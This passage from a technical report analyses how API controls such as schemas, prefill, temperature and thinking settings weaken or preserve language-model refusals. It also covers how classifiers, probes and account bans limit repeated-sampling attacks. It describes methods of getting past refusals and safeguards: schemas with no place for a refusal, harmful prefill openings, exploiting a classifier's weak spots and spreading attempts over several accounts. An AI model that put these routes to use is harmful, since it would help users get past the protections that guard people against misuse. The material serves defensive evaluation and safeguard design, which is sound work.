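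Suppose a schema requires one of two labels. At that position, the model gives 97% to tokens that begin a refusal, 2% to the first label, 0.9% to the second and 0.1% to everything else. The mask removes everything except the two labels, and rescaling raises their probabilities to 69% and 31%. The program receives a valid label and no sign that the model would have refused.

A refusal disappears in this way only if no field in the schema can hold it. Number fields, yes-or-no fields and fixed lists of values can't hold a refusal unless the list includes a way to decline. If the schema has a free-text field, the model can refuse there, though the program may then store the refusal as if it were data. Any text the schema fixes in advance becomes part of the answer the model continues, so a schema can have some of the effect of prefill.

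### Letting a refusal override the schema

OpenAI and Anthropic both deal with this by letting a refusal break the format. OpenAI promised in its launch announcement, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, that models could still refuse unsafe requests, and it added a separate refusal value to the response so that developers' code could detect refusals. When a model refuses, Anthropic's API returns a stop reason of "refusal". Anthropic warns that the output may then not match the schema, because the refusal takes precedence.

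An override adds the tokens that begin a refusal to those the schema allows. In the example with two labels, the refusal would then have a probability of 97.1%. If the software allows these tokens only at the start of the output, a model that detects the harm halfway through still cannot stop.

Neither company's guide gives refusal rates with and without a schema. A tester can measure the difference by sending the same requests both ways. Some of the difference may come from the prompt, because Anthropic adds a system prompt explaining the expected format whenever a developer uses a schema. The grammar doesn't apply to the model's thinking, so a reasoning model can assess the request in ordinary prose before the constraint takes effect.

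A provider could also monitor how much probability the mask removes. In the example it removes 97.1%, which might indicate that the schema is suppressing a refusal. The signal would be unreliable for a model that hasn't been given the format, because even a helpful answer would probably begin with a sentence rather than a bracket. Explaining the format in the system prompt should reduce these false alarms. This suggestion is based only on the arithmetic and would need to be tested.

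When a refusal overrides the required output format, its effect also depends on how developers handle it. Anthropic's API returns refusals with a success status code, and Anthropic points out that monitoring based on error rates will therefore miss them. If a program treats every invalid output as a formatting error and tries again, it will sample repeatedly after a refusal, even though nobody intended to get past it. OpenAI's guide shows separate checks for refusals, content filter interruptions and outputs that reached the length limit.

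If developers add their own field for declining, its position matters because the model fills in the fields in order. OpenAI's API follows the order in the schema. Anthropic's puts required fields first and optional ones after them, so the model would reach an optional "declined" field only after writing all the required content. A required field at the top lets the model decide whether to decline before it writes the rest. The field should contain a decision and perhaps a short explanation, since Anthropic notes that a field for step-by-step reasoning may itself cause a refusal.

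### Questions with no option to refuse

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, tested whether models still refuse when a task's format doesn't include refusal as an option. They wrote 300 harmful questions in Chinese and English and tested 14 models on open-ended versions and on multiple-choice versions in which every option was harmful. In Chinese, the share of answers with concrete harmful detail, averaged over the models, rose from 4.7% for open-ended questions to 53.4% in one multiple-choice format. In English, it rose from 5.0% to 51.7%.

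The study set the format through the prompt rather than constrained decoding, so a model could always ignore the options and refuse in its own words. An enforced schema without an override would remove that possibility. It would not necessarily produce more harm than the study found, because the researchers didn't count answers that were only an option's letter, and a schema that allows nothing else gives the user little. The risk is greater when the schema also has fields for explanations or instructions.

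Adding an explicit option to refuse made a large difference for most of the models tested. The table shows the share of harmful answers in English.

| Model | No refusal option | Refusal option added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

Llama-3.1-8B chose the refusal option in only 2.0% of cases and refused in its own words in another 33.3%. Enforcing a list of options would prevent the refusals in its own words. If the remaining answers kept their proportions, total refusals would fall from 35.3% to about 3%. A refusal option in the schema therefore can't replace an override, at least for a model that rarely chooses it.

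A system prompt about safety, with no change to the options, also reduced GPT-4o's rate to 1.3%. Training helped the Llama model more than the extra option did. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 210 harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals and 210 harmless ones paired with answers. On 60 new harmful questions in Chinese, the rate of harmful answers fell from 65.0% to zero, though with so few questions the true rate could still be as high as 5%. The harmless examples were necessary because a model first trained without them also refused harmless multiple-choice questions.

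### Prefill

If the user supplies the first $k$ tokens of an answer, the product formula covers only the rest:

$$P(y_{k+1},\dots,y_n \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_k) = \prod_{t=k+1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Suppose a model has a 1.8% chance of opening with an answering token and a 60% chance of continuing harmfully if it does. The chance of a harmful answer is then about 1.1% normally and 60% if the user supplies the opening. Asking for the same opening in the prompt has much less effect, because the model still has to generate it and can refuse instead.

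Prefill is therefore most effective against models with shallow alignment, and the most direct defense is recovery training of the kind Qi and colleagues tested. Prefill can also keep a model from reasoning about the request before it answers, if the user's text begins where the chain of thought normally would.

Developers have used prefill to start a JSON object, skip an introductory sentence, keep a character's voice or continue an answer that reached the length limit. Schemas now cover the first of these uses, and Anthropic doesn't allow prefill together with a JSON schema. Outside testers can also use prefill to score text they have chosen, which many estimates of rare harms require.

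Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 distinguishes two kinds of prefill. In partial-turn prefill, the user supplies an unfinished answer for the model to complete. The public API no longer offers this for Opus 4.6. In full-turn prefill, the conversation contains complete earlier answers that the model didn't write, some of them harmful, and the model then begins a new answer. Anthropic describes partial-turn prefill as more powerful. That fits the formula, because in full-turn prefill the model can still refuse from the first token of its new answer, although the false history may make a refusal less likely.

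In its automated audit, Anthropic measured vulnerability only to full-turn prefill. One model played the user in about 2,400 test conversations, and another scored the tested model's behavior. Opus 4.6 was slightly less vulnerable than Opus 4.5. The model playing the user could still use partial-turn prefill, because it sometimes helped to elicit the tested model's descriptions of itself. But users could no longer use partial-turn prefill, so Anthropic told the scoring model to discount many kinds of bad behavior that followed it.

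That is reasonable for estimating misuse through the current API, but the audit doesn't show how well Opus 4.6 recovers from a harmful opening, which is one of the more direct tests of whether a model's alignment is shallow. Its ability to recover would matter if someone stole the weights or the company brought prefill back. A provider that closes prefill to the public can still test it internally and publish the results.

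### Effort levels and thinking

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 also reports how four models responded to the same requests with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering. The standard set has about 6,000 handwritten prompts, which Anthropic ran in seven languages. The harder set has 70,000 machine-written harmful requests that hide their purpose and 70,000 harmless ones with elaborate justifications, all in English. Each table cell gives the rate without thinking, then with it. The first two columns are 100% minus Anthropic's figures, which are rates of harmless responses to harmful requests.

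| Model | Harmful requests answered harmfully, standard set | Harmful requests answered harmfully, harder set | Harmless requests refused, standard set | Harmless requests refused, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47% → 0.26% | 0.89% → 0.75% | 0.80% → 0.56% | 0.06% → 0.02% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43% → 0.18% | 0.87% → 0.58% | 0.74% → 0.93% | 0.95% → 0.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.63% → 1.47% | 1.56% → 1.65% | 0.10% → 0.07% | 11.69% → 5.32% |
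| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.55% → 1.05% | 0.95% → 1.81% | 0.33% → 0.20% | 7.15% → 4.87% |

On the standard set, thinking reduced harmful answers by between a third and three fifths in every model. On the harder set, it lowered the rate for both Opus models, made no clear difference for Sonnet 4.5 and nearly doubled the rate for Haiku 4.5. Haiku's increase is far larger than the reported error margins and amounts to about 600 more harmful answers across the 70,000 requests.

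Thinking also reduced refusals of harmless requests in seven of the eight comparisons. Opus 4.6 improved on both harmful and harmless requests, so thinking seems to have helped it tell them apart. In the harder set, Haiku 4.5 became more willing to answer both kinds, which looks more like a general shift toward answering. A longer chain of thought may give a small model more chances to find an innocent reading of a request that hides its purpose, but we can't tell from these figures whether that happened.

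Anthropic also had automated auditors look for misaligned behavior in Opus 4.6 over about 50 rounds, with 20 agents in each. The model reliably refused direct requests about controlled substances but occasionally answered equivalent requests worded more technically. Anthropic reports that turning off extended thinking and setting effort to low each made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, but gives no rates. The two effects may overlap, because Opus 4.6 has a mode in which the effort level influences how often it thinks.

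Thinking made less difference when a model was already answering most harmful requests. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off, and report its highest rate of harmful answers in any format. In Chinese, the rate was 86.7% with thinking on and 96.0% with it off. In English, the rates were 99.7% and 98.3%, a difference within the error margins.

These results don't support a general rule that more reasoning makes refusals stronger. A developer who lowers the effort level to save money should repeat the refusal test at that level. Claude Opus 5 lets users turn thinking off only at the lowest three of its five effort levels, which leaves eight combinations to test. This restriction does little to protect refusals because users can still combine low effort with no thinking, and the auditors found that lowering effort and turning off thinking both weakened Opus 4.6's refusals.

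Testers who compare model versions also need to check the defaults. A request that doesn't specify a thinking setting runs without thinking on Claude Opus 4.8 but with it on Opus 5, so an unchanged script would compare the two models under different conditions. Anthropic also says that thinking counts toward the limit on output length. A limit set for Opus 4.8 could therefore cut an answer short on Opus 5, and a script might wrongly record the missing text as a refusal.

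### Offering a narrower version

Constrained decoding is the easiest of these controls to justify, because an override lets the model still refuse and barely inconveniences honest users. It also handles fixed labels and valid JSON, the most common reasons for offering large logit biases and prefill. The remaining uses of large biases seem too minor to justify the risk if a provider relies on the model's refusals.

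A provider could offer logit bias or prefill more safely by first checking how the model would respond without them. Howard and colleagues' decoder does something similar for temperature by checking the greedy opening for a refusal before sampling, but their experiments didn't cover bias or prefill. A check without the prefill could miss a request that only becomes harmful with the prefilled text, so the check would have to include that text. The provider could, for example, put it in the user's message as a draft to continue. The model could then refuse, though it might also change wording the user wanted to keep.

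Restricting access to prefill is easier to justify than removing it completely, because testers need exact control over how a response begins, while most customers no longer do. A provider could let vetted testers write their own openings and let other customers choose from a short list of harmless ones. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use all of these controls, so such restrictions protect only hosted services.

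| Control | What a user gains | What a refusal loses | What a narrower version would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit bias | Control over word choice and label frequencies | Its lead over other openings, if the bias exceeds the gap | Discouraging words, with biases of at most 1 or 2 |
| Constrained decoding | Output that a program can parse | Any place in the output, if the schema has none | Nearly all uses, with a refusal that overrides the schema |
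| Prefill | An exact opening; continuation of unfinished answers; scores for chosen text | The first tokens, where many models decide whether to refuse | Complete earlier answers in a conversation; exact openings for vetted testers |
| Lower effort or no thinking | Faster and cheaper answers | Sometimes the reasoning that leads to a refusal, depending on the model and request | Low effort for most requests, with more reasoning for sensitive ones |

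## What the vendors expose and the reasons they give

By November 2026, Anthropic had stopped letting customers change the temperature, top-p or top-k on any of its current models, and those models also rejected prefill. OpenAI's recent models accept a temperature only when reasoning is off. Google kept the temperature setting for Gemini 3, but its guide advised customers not to change it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's guides give much more detail on which parameters return errors than on why.

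### The controls on each model

Anthropic's *Migration guides*, an index of instructions for moving to newer models, covers Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, but only verified organizations can use it. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out all three sampling parameters. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the breaking changes since Opus 5, and neither sampling nor prefill is among them, so Opus 5's restrictions on both still apply.

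Much of the evidence for OpenAI comes from developers who tried parameters and posted the results on the company's forum, in the threads *Temperature in GPT-5 models* and *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*. OpenAI's own December 2025 guide to GPT-5.2 gives the same basic rule. The OpenAI and Google rows describe older models than the Anthropic rows, so they are a weaker guide to what those companies offer now.

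| Model and date of the evidence | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Log-probabilities | Logit bias | Seed | Several completions | Prefill | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Nov. 2026 | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | No | No | No | No | No | Five levels, default high |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sept. 2026 | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | No | No | No | No | No | Low to max, default medium |
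| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Sept. 2026 | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | No | No | No | No | No | Five levels, default high |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Oct. 2026 | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 with effort "none", Dec. 2025 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 with higher effort, Dec. 2025 | Fixed | Fixed | – | No | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| gpt-5-chat-latest, 2025, one user's test | Yes | Yes | – | No | Yes | – | – | – | No |
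| Gemini 3 Pro, Nov. 2025 | Yes, 1.0 advised | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Open-weight model on the user's own computer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the model |

"Fixed" means the API accepts only the default. A dash means the guide or test used for that row is inconclusive on that point. In 2025 Anthropic's API had no parameters for log-probabilities, logit bias, seeds or multiple completions, and the guides for the newer models don't announce any.

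Sample code is less reliable than a vendor's documentation for learning which settings a model accepts. TanStack, which publishes a library for calling several vendors' models, has an example that sets temperature to 0.3 and top-p to 0.9 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic says that model returns an error when a request sets both. TanStack's example for Gemini 3.8 Flash sets the same two values, which shows that the library has fields for them but not that the model accepts them.

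### Anthropic's steps

In its older API reference, Anthropic allowed temperatures from 0 to 1, with 1 as the default, and recommended values near 0 for analytical and multiple-choice tasks and near 1 for creative ones. OpenAI's API accepted values up to 2, but Claude's users never had a setting above 1, which would have flattened the distribution beyond the model's own probabilities. That limit matters for judging why Anthropic removed the parameter.

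| Date | Model | Change | Reason in the guide or release note |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | All | Default top-p lowered from 0.999 to 0.99 | Better answers and fewer tool errors |
| August 2025 | Opus 4.1 | Temperature or top-p, but not both | None |
| Autumn 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Same rule | None |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Prefill rejected | None |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | Non-default temperature, top-p and top-k rejected | None; prompting recommended instead |
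| September 2026 | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Forced tool use rejected | None |
| October 2026 | Haiku 5.5 | Sampling settings and prefill rejected | None |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025). Only the top-p change has a stated reason, which is quality. The change probably affected refusals too. With top-p at 0.999, the decoder can still sample a token with a probability of 0.5% when the leading token has the other 99.5%. At 0.99, it discards that token. In a two-token model, this makes every refusal with a logit gap between 4.6 and 6.9 certain at that step, where before it was nearly certain. The toy refusal has a gap of 4, so it does not change.

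In 2025 a customer could undo the change by setting top-p back to 0.999, but on the newer models nobody outside Anthropic can. If the default is still 0.99, outside testers can't sample from the model's full distribution.

Anthropic expanded support for prefill before withdrawing it. A release note from January 2025 announced that developers could now prefill Claude's replies while using tools, but 13 months later Opus 4.6 rejected prefill altogether. The guide to Sonnet 5.5 offers a replacement for each use developers had for prefill. For a fixed format, it recommends structured outputs. For continuing an interrupted answer, it recommends pasting the unfinished text into the user's message, much like the draft arrangement that would let a model refuse. The guide also lists "unwanted refusals" among the uses, and says that clear instructions are usually enough to avoid them. So Anthropic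 knew that developers were using prefill to get past refusals, although the guide doesn't give this as the reason for removing it.

Anthropic kept the sampling rule for Opus 4.8, then extended it to Sonnet 5 and finally Haiku 5.5. Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 still accept the parameters, but Anthropic has scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on November 30, 2026 (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). A tester who wants to compare temperatures on a Claude model has to use an older one, and fewer of those remain available as Anthropic retires them.

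A related control, forced tool use, requires the model to reply by calling a given tool. A tool is a function in the developer's software, such as a weather lookup. Like a schema with no place for a refusal, a forced call prevents the model from declining in words. Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 all reject this setting. Developers can still require any tool call to match the tool's schema, but the model may answer in text instead.

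### OpenAI's link between reasoning and sampling

GPT-5 and its smaller versions return an error for any temperature except 1. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, one developer posted the error after trying 0.1 on GPT-5 nano, and another said OpenAI's earlier reasoning models (o1, o3 and o4-mini) had the same restriction. The chat version, gpt-5-chat-latest, doesn't offer a reasoning setting. A user who tried its parameters one by one reported that it accepted temperature, top-p and logit bias but not log-probabilities.

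Later models let developers switch reasoning off, which restores some of the old controls. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 guide lists temperature, top-p and log-probabilities as available only when reasoning effort is "none". According to the second forum thread, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature even if the request doesn't mention reasoning, because its default effort is "none", but GPT-5.5 has a different default and rejects the same request. The developer who posted this also found that frequency and presence penalties, which discourage repetition, worked at "none" even though they weren't in the documentation.

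To compare refusals at different temperatures on one of these models, a tester has to switch reasoning off. The results therefore only cover answers given without reasoning, and they may not carry over to the reasoning mode that customers use for harder work.

### Why a vendor might fix the settings

Safety is a weak explanation for Anthropic's sampling rule. The old maximum temperature of 1 had already ruled out the settings that make unlikely tokens more likely. Opus 4.7 removed lower temperatures and tighter truncation, which make a refusal firmer in the toy model. Anthropic gives no safety reason in the release notes above or in its guide to Opus 5, which covers the change in detail, though it may have had one that it didn't publish.

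The case is stronger for prefill, because the Sonnet 5.5 guide acknowledges its use against refusals. Even so, the safety motive is an inference.

Output quality is a better-supported reason, at least for recommending the default. Developers train reasoning models partly by sampling long chains of thought and rewarding those that reach good results, so the trained probabilities suit the sampling settings used in training. A small change can add up over a long chain. If a higher temperature gave each token an extra one in 1,000 chance of derailing the argument, a chain of 5,000 tokens would stay on track only 0.7% of the time, although a real model can recover from some errors. The problem with lower temperatures is repetition. Google warned in its Gemini 3 guide that values below 1.0 could lead to looping or worse performance on difficult mathematics and reasoning. For the same reason, Alibaba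 told Qwen3 users not to use greedy decoding in thinking mode, although it recommended a temperature of 0.6 rather than 1.

OpenAI's policy fits this explanation well, since the controls are available when reasoning is off. Anthropic's fits less well, because Opus 4.7 rejected a non-default temperature whether thinking was on or off, and thinking was off by default. Opus 5 also rejects a non-default temperature when a developer turns thinking off. A vendor can also warn customers about a setting without removing it, as Google does.

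Protection against copying explains little about why the temperature is fixed. Anthropic has taken visible steps against copying by omitting the text of the model's thinking by default and, since September 2026, tying the thinking data of new models to the account that produced it. Fixing the temperature does almost nothing by comparison. A competitor training a model on Claude's answers can sample as many as it can pay for at the default temperature, and in Nie and colleagues' experiment written solutions transferred nearly all of the gain. Withholding log-probabilities is more clearly connected to copying, given the research on recovering a model's final layer.

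Watermarking is the only explanation that Anthropic's documents connect directly with sampling settings. A text watermark is a statistical pattern that software can detect but readers can't see. The researcher Sebastian Raschka illustrates how a secret key and the preceding tokens influence which token the decoder picks. This works only when the choice of token can vary. Greedy decoding allows no variation, and a low temperature or tight truncation allows less. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced the method in August and said the company was adopting it to comply with the EU AI Act.

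Anthropic began marking text from Sonnet 4.6 in November. That model is the only watermarked one known to accept other sampling settings, and Anthropic warns that its output may not reliably carry the mark when a customer changes temperature, top-p or top-k. Fixing the settings avoids that problem. But Opus 4.7 introduced the fixed-settings rule in April, four months before the announcement, and newer models might have both features just because they are newer. Watermarking is a good reason to keep the rule now, but it is unknown whether it was the original reason.

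If the watermark's key and the preceding tokens fully determined each token, the same request would always get the same answer, and the formulas for independent attempts would not apply. The check for whether a temperature setting works would also detect this.

### What a fixed temperature achieves

Fixing the temperature at 1, when users could previously set it as high as 2, makes it harder to get past a refusal by trying repeatedly. For the toy model, which has one refusing and one answering token, the table compares how many attempts a user needs at each temperature to have the same chance of drawing the answering token at least once.

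| Lead of the refusing token, in logits | Answering token at temperature 1 | Answering token at temperature 2 | Attempts needed at 1, compared with 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 7 times as many |
| 8 | 0.034% | 1.8% | 54 times as many |
| 12 | 0.0006% | 0.25% | About 400 times as many |

The gain is largest for the firmest refusals. These numbers probably overstate the gain, because a response with a different opening is often still a refusal. Fixing the temperature also doesn't prevent repeated sampling.

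For Claude, whose maximum temperature was already 1, the first-order effect is the opposite. If a developer's application gets 10,000 requests like the toy one, none of the replies opens with the answering token under greedy decoding, but about 180 do at temperature 1. On requests that the model is inclined to answer, the fixed setting helps by making that token less likely. If the token leads by half a logit, greedy decoding picks it every time and sampling at temperature 1 picks it 62% of the time. The overall effect depends on the mix of requests. Larsen's four small models complied least at temperature 1, so that study gives no sign that the default is less safe on average, but nobody has published the comparison for a current Claude model.

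Testers lose more than attackers do. They can no longer measure how refusals change with temperature or use greedy decoding to get a nearly repeatable result from one answer. Under Larsen's recommendations, the same test suite needs five times as many answers at temperature 1 as at temperature 0.

They also gain from uniform sampling settings, because one measurement of a query risk then covers every customer. The remaining variation comes from reasoning. On Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, thinking is always on, which leaves the five effort levels to test. Sonnet 5.5 can also skip the thinking before its answer at the three lowest levels, so it has eight combinations. The levels aren't equivalent across models. Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same level. Their defaults also differ (medium for Opus 5.5, high for Opus 5), so a test script has to set the effort explicitly.

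Prompts have also become a less reliable way to suppress thinking. An instruction to answer without thinking usually works on Fable 5.1, but in Anthropic's tests it did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

Anyone who runs open weights can still set every control in the table.

### Developers' objections and the replies

Some of the complaints are about broken code. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, one developer objected that the API returns an error instead of ignoring the parameter, and another said that losing the temperature setting had unexpectedly broken their software. At least two reported going back to GPT-4.1. When Anthropic made its change, the thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* complained that the migration held more surprises than the announcement had suggested. *How are you handling the Claude Opus 4.7 migration?*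 said that teams who had tuned their sampling values now had real work to do.

For a refusal test, though, an error is better than a setting that silently has no effect.

The more serious objection concerns classification and judging, where a developer wants the most likely label every time. If a model gives one label a probability of 83% and another 17%, greedy decoding consistently returns the first, but sampling at temperature 1 returns the second in about one reply in six. Taking the majority of five replies raises the first label's probability to 96%, but costs five times as much.

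Anthropic mainly replies that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs and that developers should guide the model through prompts. This answers developers who relied on exact repetition but doesn't help those who wanted the most likely label. Rounding differences seldom change a label that is clearly the most likely, whereas sampling changes it regularly. A prompt with clear definitions may raise the 83%, but the developer can't see by how much without log-probabilities. Anthropic also added an effort level when it launched Opus 4.7, which gives developers control over cost and depth but doesn't make labels more consistent.

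OpenAI's users also asked why the restriction existed. One wrote in the GPT-5 thread that there was "no justification to be found" and guessed that random variation helps a reasoning model explore alternatives and check them. Another user guessed that temperature mattered less for a model that already tries to reason its way to a coherent answer.

The complaint in the later thread was that OpenAI's API reference doesn't list which parameters each model accepts, so developers find out from error messages. Someone replied that the organization of the documentation was part of the problem and promised to pass the complaint to the team. Anthropic has begun to publish some of this information in a form that software can read. Since October 2026, the model list returned by its API has also shown whether each model allows thinking to be turned off, so a test script can check this before running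 any tests.

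## Protecting a service whose users can sample repeatedly

A user who sends the same request a thousand times can still get a harmful answer, even if the model has been trained to refuse and the temperature is fixed. The remaining protections check the text of requests and answers, or limit what an account can do after a block. They apply at any sampling setting, since a harmful answer reads the same whatever temperature produced it.

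### Classifiers on requests and answers

A safety classifier is a model that labels text, and can block it, while the service is running. An input classifier reads the request, an output classifier reads the answer, and an exchange classifier reads both together.

An input classifier normally gives the same request the same score every time, so if a user sends a request a thousand times, it normally blocks either every attempt or none. An output classifier scores a new response on each attempt, so it may catch a harmful response on one attempt and miss one on another.

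In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured how often input classifiers miss cyberattack requests and how often they wrongly flag other requests. They compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, with a probe, which is a small classifier that uses activations the guarded model already computes and so needs almost no extra compute.

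| Type of prompt | Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | Wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Plain attack requests | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests with publicly known jailbreaks | Missed | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Attack requests that another model had rewritten as stories | Missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |

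The probe's miss rate ranged from 2.4% to 42.5% depending on the attack, so the average is a poor guide to what a determined user can achieve. Combining the probe with Flash worked better than using either alone. The probe scored every prompt, and Flash classified only those with inconclusive scores. One combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

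In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared four systems that also check the model's answers, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers working for bounties tried to get detailed answers to eight questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

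| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

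The last design needs little compute because the probe passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For that traffic, the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores. *PGuard* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a second, reasoning classifier runs only on flagged content.

The drop in compute is clear, but testers found only two, five and one vulnerabilities in the last three designs, which could easily be equally robust. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the refusal rate fell from the 0.38% reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which described Anthropic's first system of this kind. In their own comparison, though, the final design refused slightly more than the two before it. They also acknowledge that experts outside the bounty program found general ways past the third design, using automated tools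 and substantial effort.

Roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe in a test on about 7,000 stored attack conversations. The attackers weren't adapting to that probe, so someone who can experiment with the live service may succeed more often.

### Stopping an answer midway

Most chat services stream answers, displaying the text while the model is still writing. A provider can hold each answer back until it is complete and then check it, but *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out that this loses the speed advantage of streaming. The provider can instead check the text as it appears and stop the answer when it becomes harmful. The classifier in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) labels every token as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial.

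Checking every token creates many chances for a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags one token in 100,000, it will stop about 1% of harmless 1,000-token answers. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the probe's scores over neighboring tokens, so one odd token can't stop an answer. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each sentence before releasing it.

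If the service shows text immediately, the user keeps whatever appeared before the stop. Anthropic tells developers to discard such partial answers, but someone trying to get past a refusal won't. A tester should therefore judge the text already released and count the stop as a miss if that text is harmful. The test set should also include answers that begin harmlessly and become harmful later. *HaloGuard 2.0* warns that in typical test sets nearly every harmful answer is harmful from its first token, so a classifier can score well by judging only the request.

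OpenAI uses the slower method selectively. If a user may be violating its policies, OpenAI can delay streaming while it runs additional checks. If the answer fails them, the user sees none of it.

### What stopping an account achieves

Suppose a request has a query risk of 1% and an output classifier misses 2% of harmful answers. A thousand attempts produce ten harmful answers on average, and the classifier blocks 9.8 of them. Each attempt has a 0.02% chance of giving the user a harmful answer, so by the repeated-attempt formula the chance of at least one in 1,000 attempts is

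$$1-(1-0.01\times 0.02)^{1000} \approx 18\%$$

Now suppose the provider stops the account at its third blocked answer. The user gets nothing if the classifier catches the first three harmful answers, so the chance that one gets through is at most

$$1-0.98^3 \approx 5.9\%$$

For a miss rate $m$ and a limit of $k$ blocks, the bound is $1-(1-m)^k$. It doesn't depend on how many attempts the user planned, because the account closes after about 306 attempts on average. It doesn't depend on the query risk either. At a query risk of 0.1%, the user would need about 3,060 attempts to reach the third block, but the bound would still be 5.9%. False blocks only close the account sooner. The limit has to be low, however, because with ten blocks the bound is 18%, about the same as for 1,000 attempts with no limit.

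### Misses that repeat

The calculation assumes that every harmful answer has the same 2% chance of getting past the classifier, but real classifiers miss some kinds of content more often than others. The average miss rate is 2% in every row below.

| How the misses are distributed | Harmful answer in 1,000 attempts, no account limit | Account stopped at third block |
|---|---|---|
| 2% on every request | 18% | 5.9% |
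| 20% on one request in ten, none on the rest; user picks at random | 8.6% | 4.9% |
| The same; user picks a weak spot | 86% | 49% |
| 100% on one request in 50, none on the rest; user picks at random | 2% | 2% |
| The same; user picks a weak spot | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Uneven misses make it harder for a user who picks one request at random and repeats it to get past the classifier, but much easier for a user who knows its weak spot. In the last row, none of the account's requests are blocked. Anyone else who learns of the weak spot can use it until the provider fixes the classifier. A provider should therefore report the miss rate for the worst category of request as well as the average.

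A second classifier helps less when it tends to miss the same attacks as the first. If two classifiers each missed 2% of attacks independently, both would miss only 0.04%, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts got past both would be about 33%. But Cunningham and colleagues found that two classifiers fine-tuned from language models tended to score attacks alike, while a probe and such a classifier agreed less. Pairing the classifier with the probe also worked better, so it seems worth choosing a second classifier of a different type.

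### Retry limits and multiple accounts

Stopping an account limits how many attempts it can make, but doesn't make any single attempt safer. A user with four accounts has a 21.5% chance of getting a harmful answer before the last one closes, and a user with ten has a 45% chance. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the delay caused by account bans separately from the search for ways past the classifiers. In their hypothetical service, the provider suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. Identity checks make a new account harder to get. The testers who look for ways past the classifiers keep their accounts, but each time the service would have banned them, the evaluators add a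 time penalty to their score, equal to the time a second team needed to get around the identity checks.

A user can avoid triggering a block by spreading a harmful task over many requests that each look harmless, as Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They recommend defenses that examine a user's whole history, but acknowledge that users may defeat these too by changing accounts.

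A limit on retries works even when the classifier misses everything, because it caps the number of attempts. With the classifier's 2% miss rate, 50 attempts have a 1% chance of success. The provider has to count completions, since one request that returns ten completions is ten attempts. It also has to recognize reworded versions of a request, which is much harder. An ordinary rate limit is easier to enforce but only slows the user down. At 50 attempts a day, 1,000 attempts take 20 days.

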